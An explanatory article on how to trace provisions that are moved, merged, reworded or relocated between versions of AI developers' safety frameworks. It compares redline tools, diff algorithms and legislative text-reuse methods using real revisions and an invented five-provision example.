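# Matching moved, merged and renamed provisions across versions of AI safety frameworks

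## What has to be matched when a safety framework is rewritten?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states how it will assess and limit catastrophic risk from its most capable models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) counted twelve developers that had published such a framework, including Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the South Korean company Naver.

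When developers revise these documents, they may change a single footnote or rewrite the whole text. After a large revision, a promise from the main text may have moved to an appendix under a new name, been combined with another promise in one sentence, or been removed. Anyone who wants to know what the developer still promises has to match each passage of the old version with its *counterpart*, the passage of the new version that governs the same matter.

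### What a framework contains

Most frameworks have four working parts, and the cybersecurity rules in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) show how they connect.

A *capability threshold* describes an ability that would make a model dangerous. OpenAI has two for cybersecurity. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit cyberattacks, for instance by automating a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if, given tools, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks from a single high-level goal.

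*Evaluations* are the tests that show whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before deployment and records the results in a Capabilities Report. If the results are unclear, it can add slower tests, such as having experts try to draw the dangerous ability out of the model.

*Safeguards* are the protections required at a threshold. At its High threshold, OpenAI requires security controls and protection against misuse before it deploys a model externally, and protection against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. At Critical, it promises to halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

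*Governance* provisions set out who makes decisions. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board of directors may reverse the decision.

The wording of a threshold affects which promises apply to a model. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI judged that its model Astra met the Critical cybersecurity threshold. Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at that level. If OpenAI had defined Critical a little more narrowly in 2025, different promises would have applied.

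Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists its thresholds in a table, with one column for the company's own plans and another for its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments, and promises regular Risk Reports on its models. Statements that commit the company to different degrees therefore sit close together, and a sentence that moves from the company column to the industry column can keep most of its wording but no longer bind the company.

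A *provision* is any identifiable part of a framework, such as a section, definition, threshold or sentence. A *commitment* is a provision in which the developer binds itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". Zhu traced 73 commitments from the first version of Anthropic's policy and 41 from the first version of OpenAI's.

### Why outsiders compare versions

Developers usually give some account of what they changed, in a changelog, an announcement or a *redline*, a copy marked up to show deletions and insertions to the earlier text. These accounts vary a lot in detail. Anthropic's changelog entry for version 3.0 has two sentences, one calling the update a comprehensive rewrite and the other linking to a blog post.

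The accounts can also give an incomplete impression of how the text changed. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that version 2 brought stronger requirements for minimizing risk. The newsletter ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible than the old, but objected that the sections on safeguards gave no level of assurance, which left the document as not much of a commitment. Zhu traced the old commitments one at a time and found that 32 had changed in substance, of which 30 had become weaker or were no longer in the framework. These judgments are compatible, because OpenAI was describing its new requirements and Zhu was following the old ones, with ten additions counted separately.

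Across eight revisions for which the developer had published some account, Zhu identified 392 *material changes*, meaning changes to a commitment's scope, threshold, actor, strength, disclosure or consequence. For 30 percent, the developer's account gave no sign of the change. For another 34 percent, it named the commitment or its general class but left out the direction or substance of the change. The exact percentages warrant some caution because Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, Zhu was the only human coder, and the models agreed only moderately with Zhu's codes when distinguishing vague announcements from real ones.

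Gaps in the disclosure rules give outsiders another reason to compare versions. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 1, 2026, requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new text with a justification within thirty days. Signatories to the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must attach a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, and must send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. As Zhu points out, neither regime requires the developer to list the individual commitments it altered. An auditor who checks a company's conduct only against the current text will therefore accept every unannounced loosening as part of the baseline.

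### The versions

Most of the real cases below come from two frameworks. Anthropic (2026) lists its versions and their effective dates on its policy page, and the changelog in version 3.4 extends the list to July 2026.

| Framework | Version | Date | What the developer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First version |
| | 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Separated capability thresholds from required safeguards; lengthened the testing interval from three months to six |
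| | 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the threats its security standard must withstand |
| | 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Comprehensive rewrite |
| | 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarified the threshold for automated AI research |
| | 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, powers over external review |
| | 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
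| | 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Revised the automated-research threshold again; changed who on staff sees unredacted Risk Reports |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta | December 18, 2023 | First version |
| | 2 | April 15, 2025 | Revised the risk categories it tracks; dropped the "low" and "medium" levels |

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy took effect on March 31, 2025, between versions 2.0 and 2.2. Anthropic published redlines for 2.2 and for 3.1 to 3.4, but not for the comprehensive rewrite. OpenAI may soon replace version 2 of its framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on August 18 that the company was rewriting it.

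A version number does not always identify a single text. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file with a slightly different one under the same label. Most of the differences were trivial. OpenAI's June 2025 replacement of version 2, for example, changed only typography and a duplicated passage. But Meta deleted a few words from the scope statement of its version 1.1, so the framework no longer covered models that only matched the frontier. Before matching provisions, analysts have to record which file they are using as the old version and when they downloaded it.

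### What can happen to a provision

In the simplest case, the developer has *kept* a provision, with the same words in the same place. Small revisions keep most provisions. Zhu's comparison of Anthropic's versions 3.0 and 3.1 covers 61 commitments, 56 of which carried over with no change of substance.

A *reworded* provision covers the same matter in different words, and the difference may be cosmetic or considerable. Microsoft first promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, then changed this to at least every twelve months in its February 2026 version. When a developer has *renamed* something, the new label may refer to the same thing or to something else. Meta replaced "internal deployment" with "closed deployment" in a list of release types, which Zhu judged to be only a change of terminology. Zhu coded another change, from three named councils to an "appropriate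 governance function", as a weakening because readers can no longer tell which body is responsible.

A provision may also have *moved within the document*. In version 2, OpenAI moved its nuclear and radiological category into a new group called Research Categories. In a *split*, one old provision becomes several. For example, in version 2.1 Anthropic divided its threshold for AI research and development into two, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress. In a *merge*, several old provisions become one.

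The remaining provisions are no longer in the framework's binding text. A *relocated* provision now appears only in a *companion document*, which the developer publishes alongside the framework, or in a section of recommendations. One companion document, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), explains how the company's practices align with legal requirements in California and the EU. A *removed* provision has no counterpart in any of the texts the analyst has agreed to search. An analyst who reads only the framework will therefore record some provisions as removed that an analyst who also reads the companion documents would record as relocated.

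A provision often undergoes several of these changes at once. For example, a developer may merge two sentences, reword the result and move it to another chapter. New versions also contain *additions*, which are provisions with no predecessor. An analyst who misses a counterpart will wrongly record the old passage as a removal and the new one as an addition.

### An invented example

The table shows how these cases combine in a fictitious framework with five provisions. It lists each old provision beside what the developer did with it in the new version.

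| | Old version | New version | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "We will test every model for biological risk every three months." | "We will test every model for biological and cyber risk every six months." | Merged with 2 and reworded |
| 2 | "We will test every model for cyber risk every three months." | The same sentence as for 1 | Merged with 1 and reworded |
| 3 | "We will pause training if safeguards are not ready." | In an annex: "Developers should pause training if safeguards are not ready." | Relocated and reworded |
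| 4 | "An outside auditor will review our security each year." | The same words, in a separate security document | Relocated |
| 5 | "The Safety Board must approve each release." | "The Deployment Committee must approve each release." | Renamed |

The pause provision used to state what "we will" do and now states what "developers should" do. The company's own promise has left the binding text, and the version in the annex is a recommendation to the industry. Matching by position alone would miss this change, because the annex is part of the same document and the sentence would count only as moved.

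Suppose an analyst counts deleted sentences. None of the five old sentences appears word for word in the new framework, so all five count as deleted, and the developer seems to have started again from scratch. The new framework contains three sentences that the old one lacked, so subtracting one total from the other gives a net loss of two.

Counting obligations gives different answers. Every old provision has a counterpart somewhere, so by the strictest test the developer has removed nothing. But the developer no longer promises to pause in any document, so one obligation has been lost. If only the framework's own binding text counts, the yearly audit has been lost too, which makes two. (Whether an analyst should treat a relocated promise as deleted is a separate question.) The testing provisions remain but are weaker, because each model now undergoes two biological and two cyber tests a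 year instead of four of each.

| What the analyst counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Old sentences that do not appear word for word in the new framework | 5 |
| Old sentences minus new sentences | 2 |
| Old provisions with no counterpart in any document | 0 |
| Promises the developer no longer makes in any document | 1 (the pause) |
| Promises no longer in the framework's binding text | 2 (the pause and the audit) |

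The table shows a net loss of two sentences and two obligations missing from the binding text, but these figures match only by coincidence. The net loss comes from merging the two testing provisions and losing the audit provision. The missing obligations are the audit and the pause, and the pause doesn't affect the net loss because a sentence about pausing remains. An analyst who relied on the sentence count could therefore report the right number of missing obligations but identify the wrong provisions.

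The approval provision is the one that can't be matched from the text alone. If the Deployment Committee is the old Safety Board with a new name, nothing of substance has changed. But if it is a different body, made up, say, of managers who want the release to go ahead, the developer has materially changed who gives approval. The wording is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as a description of the committee's members. A rule for deciding when two passages are counterparts therefore has to cover evidence from outside the text.

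A count of deletions can also understate how much a framework has been weakened. If the developer had kept all five sentences word for word but added a definition restricting "model" to systems above a certain size, the count would be zero, even though the provisions that refer to a "model" would cover fewer systems than before.

In real revisions, too, most weakening happens in provisions that remain in the framework. Among the material changes in the eight revisions Zhu studied, 187 weakened a commitment or took it out of the framework. Developers removed 31 of these commitments outright and relocated eight. The other 148, nearly four in five, had a weaker counterpart in the new framework.

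## What does a redline show when text has moved?

A redline program compares two versions of a text and marks whatever it finds only in the old version as a deletion and whatever it finds only in the new one as an insertion. Most of these programs look for text that has stayed in the same order, so they can mark a moved provision as deleted from its old place and inserted in its new one, even if the developer hasn't changed a word of it.

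### How a comparison program works

The program splits both texts into units, usually lines or words, and finds their *longest common subsequence*, the longest list of units that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It leaves these units unmarked. If the old text has m units, the new one has n, and the common subsequence has L, the redline marks m − L units as deleted and n − L as inserted.

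The textbook way to find L is to fill in a grid. Write L(i, j) for the length of the longest common subsequence of the first i units of the old text and the first j units of the new one. The value is 0 if i or j is 0. Otherwise the program applies two rules:

- If old unit i and new unit j are the same, L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1.
- If they differ, L(i, j) is the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1).

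The last three provisions of the invented framework cover pausing, audits and approval. Suppose for now that the developer drops the audit provision and puts approval before the pause, without rewording either sentence. If each whole sentence is one unit, the grid looks like this, with the old version down the side and the new one across the top.

| | (start) | Approval | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
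| (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pause | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Audit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Approval | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom right cell gives L = 1, although both versions contain the same two sentences. The pause comes before approval in the old version and after it in the new one, so a list of sentences that appear in the same order in both versions can include only one of them. The program keeps one sentence and marks the other as deleted from its old place and inserted in its new one. Keeping either sentence gives L = 1, so the programmer's tie-breaking rule determines which one seems to have moved.

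In the original example, the developer also reworded the sentences, and the new version has them in the order testing, approval, pause, because the pause provision is in an annex at the end. If the program compares whole sentences, it finds none in common and marks five deletions and three insertions. If it compares words and ignores punctuation, the longest common subsequence is 18 words, out of 47 in the old version and 29 in the new one.

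Eleven of those 18 words come from the testing provisions, where the redline is easy to follow. It keeps "We will test every model for biological", replaces the words between "biological" and "cyber" with "and", and changes "three" to "six". The other seven are "pause training if safeguards are not ready". The old and new approval sentences share five words, but the program can't keep both those and the seven from the pause sentence, so it keeps the longer run. It therefore marks the approval sentence as deleted in one place and inserted in another, and leaves most of the pause sentence unmarked, with "We will" changed to "Developers should". The pause provision is the one that moved to the annex, but a reader would conclude from the redline that the approval provision had moved and the pause provision had stayed put.

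The audit sentence appears only as a deletion. Its exact copy is in a separate security document, which nobody gave to the program.

The unit of comparison matters in real frameworks too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) described developers who "moved forward training" their systems, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) added the word "with" to that passage. The extra word shifted the line breaks through the end of the paragraph. A line-by-line comparison would mark four lines as deleted and four as inserted, while a word-by-word comparison would mark one inserted word.

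### Programs that look for moves

*A Technique for Isolating Differences Between Files* (Paul Heckel, 1978) describes a method that can recognise moved text. The method counts how often each line occurs in each file. If a line occurs exactly once in each, it pairs the two copies, wherever they are. It then works outward from each of these pairs, matching the lines above and below for as long as they are identical. Paired lines that are now in a different order have moved, and unpaired lines were deleted or inserted.

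Applied to words instead of lines, Heckel's method pairs 22 words in the invented example, four more than the longest common subsequence. It keeps the common words of both the approval and pause sentences and can report that the sentences have changed order. It misses "months", which can't be an anchor because it occurs twice in the old version, and can't be matched through its neighbours because "three" changed to "six". This problem is worse in longer documents, because a framework repeats most of its vocabulary many times, leaving few words to serve as anchors. Whole sentences are more often unique, but a single edit stops a sentence from matching its old version.

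Walter Tichy took a different approach in *The String-to-String Correction Problem with Block Moves* (1984). His program builds the new text out of pieces copied from the old one. Starting at the beginning of the new text, it finds the longest run of units from that point that also occurs anywhere in the old text, copies it as one block, and repeats from where that block ends. It adds any unit that doesn't occur in the old text. Tichy proved that this procedure copies everything that can be copied, using the fewest possible blocks.

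For the invented example, the program needs six blocks and six added words ("and", "six", "Deployment", "Committee", "Developers" and "should"). Order no longer matters, and the program can reuse a passage from the old version, which helps when a developer has repeated one promise in several sections. But two of the six blocks are single words, "months" and "The". Tichy wanted to store successive versions of a file compactly, so for him a one-word block is merely inefficient. An analyst looking for counterparts would have to set a minimum block length, because almost any two English texts contain the word "the".

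Both methods find moved text only where the wording is the same. To find a sentence that has been both moved and reworded, a program needs a measure of similarity and a rule for how similar two sentences must be to count as a match.

### What a similarity cut-off decides

Git, the program most software developers use to track versions, has a widely used rule of this kind. When someone renames a file, Git at first detects one deleted file and one new file. It then calculates what percentage of the larger file's content is in both. By default, it reports a rename if the result is at least 50 percent, and otherwise a deletion and an addition.

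The same formula works on provisions if we count words. For each old provision, the table gives the closest sentence in the new framework and the share of the longer sentence's words that appear in both sentences.

| Old provision | Closest new sentence | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Biological testing | Combined testing sentence | 10 of 13 words, 77% |
| Cyber testing | Combined testing sentence | 10 of 13 words, 77% |
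| Pause | Recommendation in the annex | 7 of 9 words, 78% |
| Audit | Approval sentence | 1 of 9 words, 11% |
| Approval | Approval sentence | 5 of 7 words, 71% |

With a cut-off of 50 percent, only the audit provision has no counterpart in the framework, so the analyst records one removal. At 75 percent, the approval provision also counts as removed, and at 80 percent all five do. The texts are the same each time, so a reader given only the number of removals can't tell why it is one, two or five.

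Git prints the similarity beside each rename it reports, but a pair that scores 49 percent appears as an ordinary deletion and an ordinary addition, with nothing to connect them. When looking for renames, Git also matches each new file with at most one old file. If each provision had its own file, Git could pair the combined testing sentence with the biological provision or the cyber provision but not both, so a merge would always show at least one provision as deleted.

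A high score also doesn't mean that little has changed. The pause provision has the highest score in the table, although the developer no longer promises to pause. The approval provision has the lowest score of the four with a real counterpart, but it may have changed in name only. The measure gives "we will" and "developers should" no more weight than any other two words. A cut-off can help an analyst find passages to read side by side, but it can't show whether the new version still makes the same promise.

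### How lawyers mark moved text

Lawyers use redlines to check what the other side has changed in a draft contract. Redlines conventionally strike through deleted text and underline inserted text, and many comparison programs mark moves separately. Microsoft Word by default puts a green double strikethrough on a moved passage in its old place and a green double underline in its new one. The comparison program from Workshare, now part of the legal software company Litera, lists "moved from" and "moved to" in the legend of its marked copies, along with "moved deletion" for words cut from a passage while moving it. Word users can turn off move marking in the comparison settings, in which case a moved passage appears as a deletion and an insertion. A reader therefore needs to know the settings before inferring anything from the absence of green text.

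Lawyers also choose which earlier draft to compare against. A *version-to-version* redline compares each draft with the one just before it. A *cumulative* redline compares the latest draft with a fixed starting point, such as the first draft or the signed contract. Suppose a developer moves its pause promise to an annex without rewording it, and one version later changes "We will" to "Developers should". The first version-to-version redline shows a move with no change of wording, and the next shows a two-word edit in an annex, so each change looks minor. A cumulative redline would show the old promise in the main text and the recommendation in the annex together. But a cumulative redline leaves out anything the developer added in one version and deleted in the next, so someone who wants to know which promises were in force last spring needs the version-to-version series.

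Anthropic's redlines compare each version with the one before it. The company rewrote its threshold for automated AI research in version 3.1 and revised it again in version 3.4, so the latest redline shows the second change but not the first. Anyone can make a cumulative redline from the published files, but errors in the files can add false differences. Zhu found that the text of Microsoft's original 2025 file came out broken, with "lor" for "low or" and "thresh" for "threshold". Microsoft later replaced the file, and a program comparing the two would mark the repairs as edits.

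### Anthropic's redline record

Zhu's list of version pairs contains eight revisions of Anthropic's policy, five of them with a redline (the main text of the paper puts the total at seven). No other developer in the study published one. The redline for version 2.2 shows the method at its best, because the only change was to a footnote and a reader could easily miss it in an unmarked copy. The old footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats the security standard had to withstand. According to Anthropic's summary, the new one excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders.

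Zhu traced one of the five redlined revisions in full, from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline has 15 marked blocks. Six are editorial: the version number, the date, two one-word insertions, the new changelog entry, and a sentence that permits something without requiring it. The other nine make up five material changes, of which Zhu coded four as weakenings and one as an addition. Counting marked blocks would have given three times the number of material changes. To avoid this kind of overcount, Zhu had decided before coding not to treat every textual edit as a change.

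The redline marks all five changes. Anthropic also described the update in a note on its policy page and an entry in the policy's changelog, but these accounts left two of the five changes unclear. One concerns how the company uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports, which the changelog mentions without indicating whether the commitment became stronger or weaker. The other concerns which internal models a Risk Report has to cover. Version 3.0 required coverage if a model could pose significant risks beyond those of the company's public models, and version 3.1 changed the comparison. Neither account mentions that change. The note describes two clarifications that don't significantly change the substance, and beyond those only "smaller edits for style and clarity".

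Anthropic does not state, in the redline or any other text, whether these two changes mean that more or fewer models now need a report. Readers who find the changes in the redline still have to compare the wordings and judge the effect for themselves.

Even when the developer explains a change, its direction can be hard to read off the marked text. In version 3.0, a model reached the threshold for automated research if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic explained that readers could have taken this to mean doubling the productivity of researchers, when it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities. Version 3.1 replaced the sentence with two alternatives:

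- The company's models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- Progress in AI capabilities is running, or Anthropic expects it to run, at double the rate there would be without significant help from AI, and automation is plausibly a substantial part of the reason.

A new footnote gives the arithmetic. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, so effective scale would have to grow about 9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year.

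Some of these changes make the threshold easier to reach, and others make it harder. The first alternative gives a model another way to meet the threshold. But the second requires a plausible link to automation, which the old sentence did not mention, and it compares progress with what would happen without AI's help instead of with progress from 2018 to 2024. If progress has sped up since 2024 for other reasons, such as larger computing budgets, a doubling is now harder to reach. The redline shows all of these changes as one struck-out sentence followed by several inserted ones.

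The trace is good evidence that a redline catches small edits made in place, but weak evidence about moved text, because Zhu recorded no relocated commitment in this revision and both versions have the same sections in the same order. Zhu also acknowledges that giving redlines a perfect score for disclosure is partly circular, since a marked-up copy contains every change by construction.

### Why a redline of a rewrite is of little use

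Anthropic didn't publish a redline for version 3.0, its largest revision. Instead it published an account of its reasons. Zhu counted 14,274 words but only three discrete items in this account, compared with 86 material changes in the revision. The account fully identified 28 of those changes, partly identified 31, and didn't identify the other 27.

A redline would have contained all 86, but a reader would have struggled to find them. A redline marks m + n − 2L units, counting deletions and insertions. As the common subsequence gets shorter, this number approaches m + n, the combined length of the two documents. A redline of a small revision is mostly unmarked text, but in a redline of a full rewrite nearly all the old text is struck out and nearly all the new text is underlined, so the reader is in effect looking at two whole documents.

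The opening sentences of the two versions show how this would look. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) began with a 39-word sentence that described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 begins with a 17-word sentence that calls it a "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks". Their longest common subsequence has seven words. Five are "our Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)", and the other two are "catastrophic" and "risks", which were 13 words apart and unrelated in the old sentence. A word-by-word redline would leave both unmarked, as if they had survived from the old text, and strike out everything between them. Such matches occur throughout a comparison of unrelated passages and make the result harder to read than two clean copies.

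The rest of the policy changed on a similar scale. Zhu traced 69 commitments from version 2.2, and by subtraction only nine came through the rewrite without a material change. Of the 60 commitments in version 3.0, 56 came through to version 3.1 (the 61 in Zhu's comparison include one addition). Anthropic has kept the new structure since then, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has the same numbered sections in the same order as version 3.0. A redline between any two versions in the 3 series is therefore still readable.

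This is a problem for Zhu's proposal that the law should require developers to list every material change and its direction. Zhu suggests that a redline would satisfy such a duty mechanically, but warns that developers could mark every edit without flagging the material ones. For a one-footnote revision like version 2.2, the redline and the list would be nearly the same. For a rewrite like version 3.0, a developer could publish a redline with almost every line marked, and readers would still have to work out which new passage replaced which old one. They would have to ignore the order of the text and search the whole new version for passages that resemble each old commitment, which is what text-reuse methods are for.

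## How do text-reuse methods find a provision that has moved?

*Text reuse* is the reappearance of a passage, exact or altered, in another document or elsewhere in the same one. Plagiarism checkers look for it, as do historians who trace reprinted speeches through old newspapers. The work closest to matching framework provisions comes from political scientists who study how laws are made, because legislators often move text between bills.

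The Affordable Care Act, the American health reform of 2010, is an extreme case. Its bill number, HR 3590, first belonged to a six-page proposal on mortgage subsidies for service members. The Senate replaced that text with 906 pages on health care. A redline of the two versions would not show where the new provisions came from. *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2014) looks for their origins in other bills. It searches for "policy ideas", which it defines as statutory language that lays down what governments, companies or citizens can or cannot do. A commitment in a safety framework is similar, except that the developer binds itself.

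### Narrowing the search

Aligning two passages word by word is slow, so these methods begin by discarding pairs that have little in common. Wilkerson and colleagues split every bill of the 2009–10 Congress into sections, which gave them 119,704 distinct sections and 7.2 billion possible pairs. They indexed every run of ten words that occurred more than once, threw out very common runs, and kept only the pairs that shared at least five of the remaining runs. The runs may overlap, so a pair can qualify by sharing 14 words in a row. About 1.6 million pairs qualified.

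Other projects use a search engine to narrow the candidates. The *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, from the Data Science for Social Good (DSSG) fellowship, looks for text that lobbyists wrote and state legislators adopted. It searches more than 500,000 state bills and 2,400 pieces of model legislation for the 100 documents most similar to the one in question, and aligns only those. In *Text as Policy*, Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018) used largely the same state bills and retrieved 500 candidates for each. They considered the ten-word runs too strict for text from fifty legislatures, where a different state name or a formatting change is enough to break a run.

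This first step limits what a method can find. In the invented framework, an old sentence and a new one share at most seven consecutive words, so the ten-word filter would discard every pair before alignment. It would even miss the audit sentence, which the developer copied exactly into a separate security document, because that sentence has only nine words.

### Local alignment

The methods then compare the remaining pairs using an algorithm that Smith and Waterman published in 1981 for genetic sequences. It fills in a grid much like the one for the longest common subsequence, but with points for agreement and penalties for disagreement. Wilkerson and colleagues compared characters, while DSSG compared words, adding 2 for a match and subtracting 1 for a mismatch or a gap (a word in one passage with no counterpart in the other).

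Write H(i, j) for the best score of any alignment that ends at word i of the old passage and word j of the new one. The value is 0 if i or j is 0. Otherwise it is the largest of four numbers:

- H(i−1, j−1) + 2 if the two words are the same, or H(i−1, j−1) − 1 if they differ
- H(i−1, j) − 1, which skips a word of the old passage
- H(i, j−1) − 1, which skips a word of the new passage
- 0, which gives up on the alignment so far and starts again

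The zero makes the alignment *local*. Because the score can't fall below zero, mismatches before a matching passage don't count against it. When the grid is full, the program finds the highest value and traces back from it until it reaches a zero. The words along that path are the matching passage, and the highest value is its score.

The biological testing sentence and the merged sentence that replaced it give this path:

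| Old version | New version | Points | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|
| We will test every model for biological | We will test every model for biological | 7 × 2 | 14 |
| (gap) | and | −1 | 13 |
| (gap) | cyber | −1 | 12 |
| risk every | risk every | 2 × 2 | 16 |
| three | six | −1 | 15 |
| months | months | 2 | 17 |

An unchanged copy of the 11-word sentence would have scored 22. The cyber testing sentence also scores 17, though its gap falls on "biological and".

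The score for the pause sentence stays at zero through the opening words, because "We will" and "Developers should" give two mismatches. Seven matches in a row, starting at "pause", then bring it to 14 of a possible 18. The approval sentence scores 8 of 14, all from "must approve each release", because the two mismatches after its matching first word cancel that word's points.

Here are the scores for every old sentence against every new one:

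| Old provision | Combined testing sentence | Approval sentence | Recommendation in the annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological testing | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyber testing | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Pause | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| Audit | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Approval | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The program aligns each pair of sentences separately, so their order no longer matters. It finds both the pause sentence in the annex and the approval sentence in its new place, whereas an ordinary redline could match only one of them. It can also match several old sentences to one new sentence, so both testing provisions lead to the merged sentence. The audit provision has no real match in the framework, but it scores 18 out of 18 in the security document if the analyst adds that document to the comparison.

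An alignment shows where text went but little about its force, so a high score is no better than a high similarity percentage as evidence that the developer still makes the same promise. Changing "three" to "six" made testing half as frequent and lowered the score by three points, because the mismatch lost one point where a match would have earned two. Changing "three" to "two" would have made testing more frequent, and the score would also have been 17.

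In real laws too, a long text match can contain a small change that matters. Wilkerson and colleagues illustrate their method with a provision on breastfeeding at work, which first appeared in a Senate bill that never left committee. The bill would have required employers to "make reasonable efforts to provide a place" for expressing milk. The enacted law drops the words about reasonable efforts and requires employers to provide the place. The algorithm records this as a gap of some forty characters within a long match. Wilkerson and colleagues judged that both texts clearly propose the same policy idea, which is fair for tracing whose idea became law. But the difference matters a good deal to an employer, and an analyst of safety frameworks would code a change like it as material.

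### How well the scores identify a shared provision

Wilkerson and colleagues sampled 3,400 alignments involving the final text of the Affordable Care Act to learn which scores indicate a shared policy idea. Three people judged whether each alignment contained one, and they agreed in more than 90 percent of cases. About 16 percent of the alignments contained a shared policy idea. Another 15 percent matched provisions that resembled each other but differed in topic or in what they authorised, such as education subsidies for nurses and for dentists. The largest group was boilerplate, such as clauses that set up commissions or require reports.

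The researchers trained one classifier to remove boilerplate and then fitted a model that used only the alignment score. The fitted cut-off was 1,046 points. The model was 92 percent accurate and found 97.3 percent of the true matches (its *recall*), but only 65 percent of the matches it reported were true (its *precision*). Most of the errors were boilerplate that the first classifier had missed. After the team labelled 2,000 more alignments to improve that step, the method linked 312 of the Act's 432 substantive sections to earlier bills.

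The high recall was measured on a sample from the higher-scoring half of the alignments, and only pairs that shared several ten-word runs had reached the alignment stage. The sample therefore excluded old ideas that a drafter had put into entirely new words, so failing to match them would not have lowered the recall.

Linder and colleagues checked their alignment scores against outside evidence to see how well they measured policy similarity between bills. One check used tables in which the National Conference of State Legislatures groups bills on the same subject. The team took 1,000 bills from 34 of these tables and tested whether a high score between two bills predicted that they shared a table. Scores above 100 usually did, but recall was close to zero. On a summary measure that combines precision and recall, alignment scored 0.17, simple word overlap 0.15 and random guessing 0.06. Much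 of the low recall is probably because two legislatures can regulate the same thing without borrowing a sentence. The team also found more reused text between states that tend to copy each other's policies, and between bills whose sponsors are close in ideology. The link with ideology was weak for typical pairs of bills and strong only among the highest scores.

High precision with low recall suits a researcher who wants a few thousand good examples from 225 million alignments. Someone matching two versions of a safety framework needs high recall, even at low precision. A false match takes a minute to read, but a missed counterpart means wrongly recording that the developer removed a promise.

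DSSG acknowledges the same weakness in its own tool, which misses bills rewritten to avoid detection. Its main example is a 2015 Wisconsin abortion bill that matched a 2012 Louisiana bill almost perfectly, with differences such as a misspelling or "16" for "sixteen". The tool treats each of those differences as a full mismatch, and one improvement DSSG wanted to make was to give credit for synonyms.

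### Methods that look beyond identical words

Later methods change either what counts as an edit or what counts as a match. DocuToads, a program by Hermansson and Cross, counts a transposition as a separate type of edit, so users can tell moved text from deleted text in the totals. It can still detect a move only if the words remain recognisably the same.

In *Text reuse and Paraphrase Detection with Semantical Smith-Waterman Local Alignment*, Furnas changed the penalty for a mismatch. His version looks up both words in a *word embedding*, a table that gives each word a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text, so that words used in similar ways have similar numbers. The more similar the two words' numbers are, the smaller the penalty, and close synonyms can add points. He tested it on about 893,000 tweets by members of Congress and their challengers.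 The pairs that gained most included two Armed Forces Day messages, one thanking those "serving our nation" and the other those "who serve our country".

This tolerance can do harm when the text is a commitment. Embeddings tend to place number words near one another because people use them in similar sentences. Suppose "three" and "six" had a similarity of 0.9 on a scale where 1 means the same. Under Furnas's formula, with a gap still subtracting one point, the pair would add 0.8 points instead of subtracting one, and the merged testing sentence's score would rise from 17 to 18.8. The method would then treat a change that halves the frequency of testing as a swap of near-synonyms. Furnas points out that changing one "shall" to "may" can significantly alter a provision in legislation, so exact matching may be the right choice there, and suggests that a future version could give extra weight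 to the difference between compulsory and optional words.

In *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills*, Kim, Griggs and colleagues (2021) trained language models to classify pairs of passages instead of using an alignment score. Nine annotators labelled 4,721 pairs of subsections from the Congress that Wilkerson and colleagues had studied. The table gives the five labels and the best model's *F1* score, which is out of 100 and is high only if precision and recall are both high.

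| Label | Meaning | Pairs | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Same text | 801 | 96.9 |
| Almost identical | Small changes of wording, nearly the same legislative idea | 524 | 77.6 |
| Related | More than half of the text in common | 679 | 76.3 |
| Partially related | Less than half of the text in common | 300 | 51.9 |
| Unrelated | No shared policy idea | 2,417 | 97.1 |

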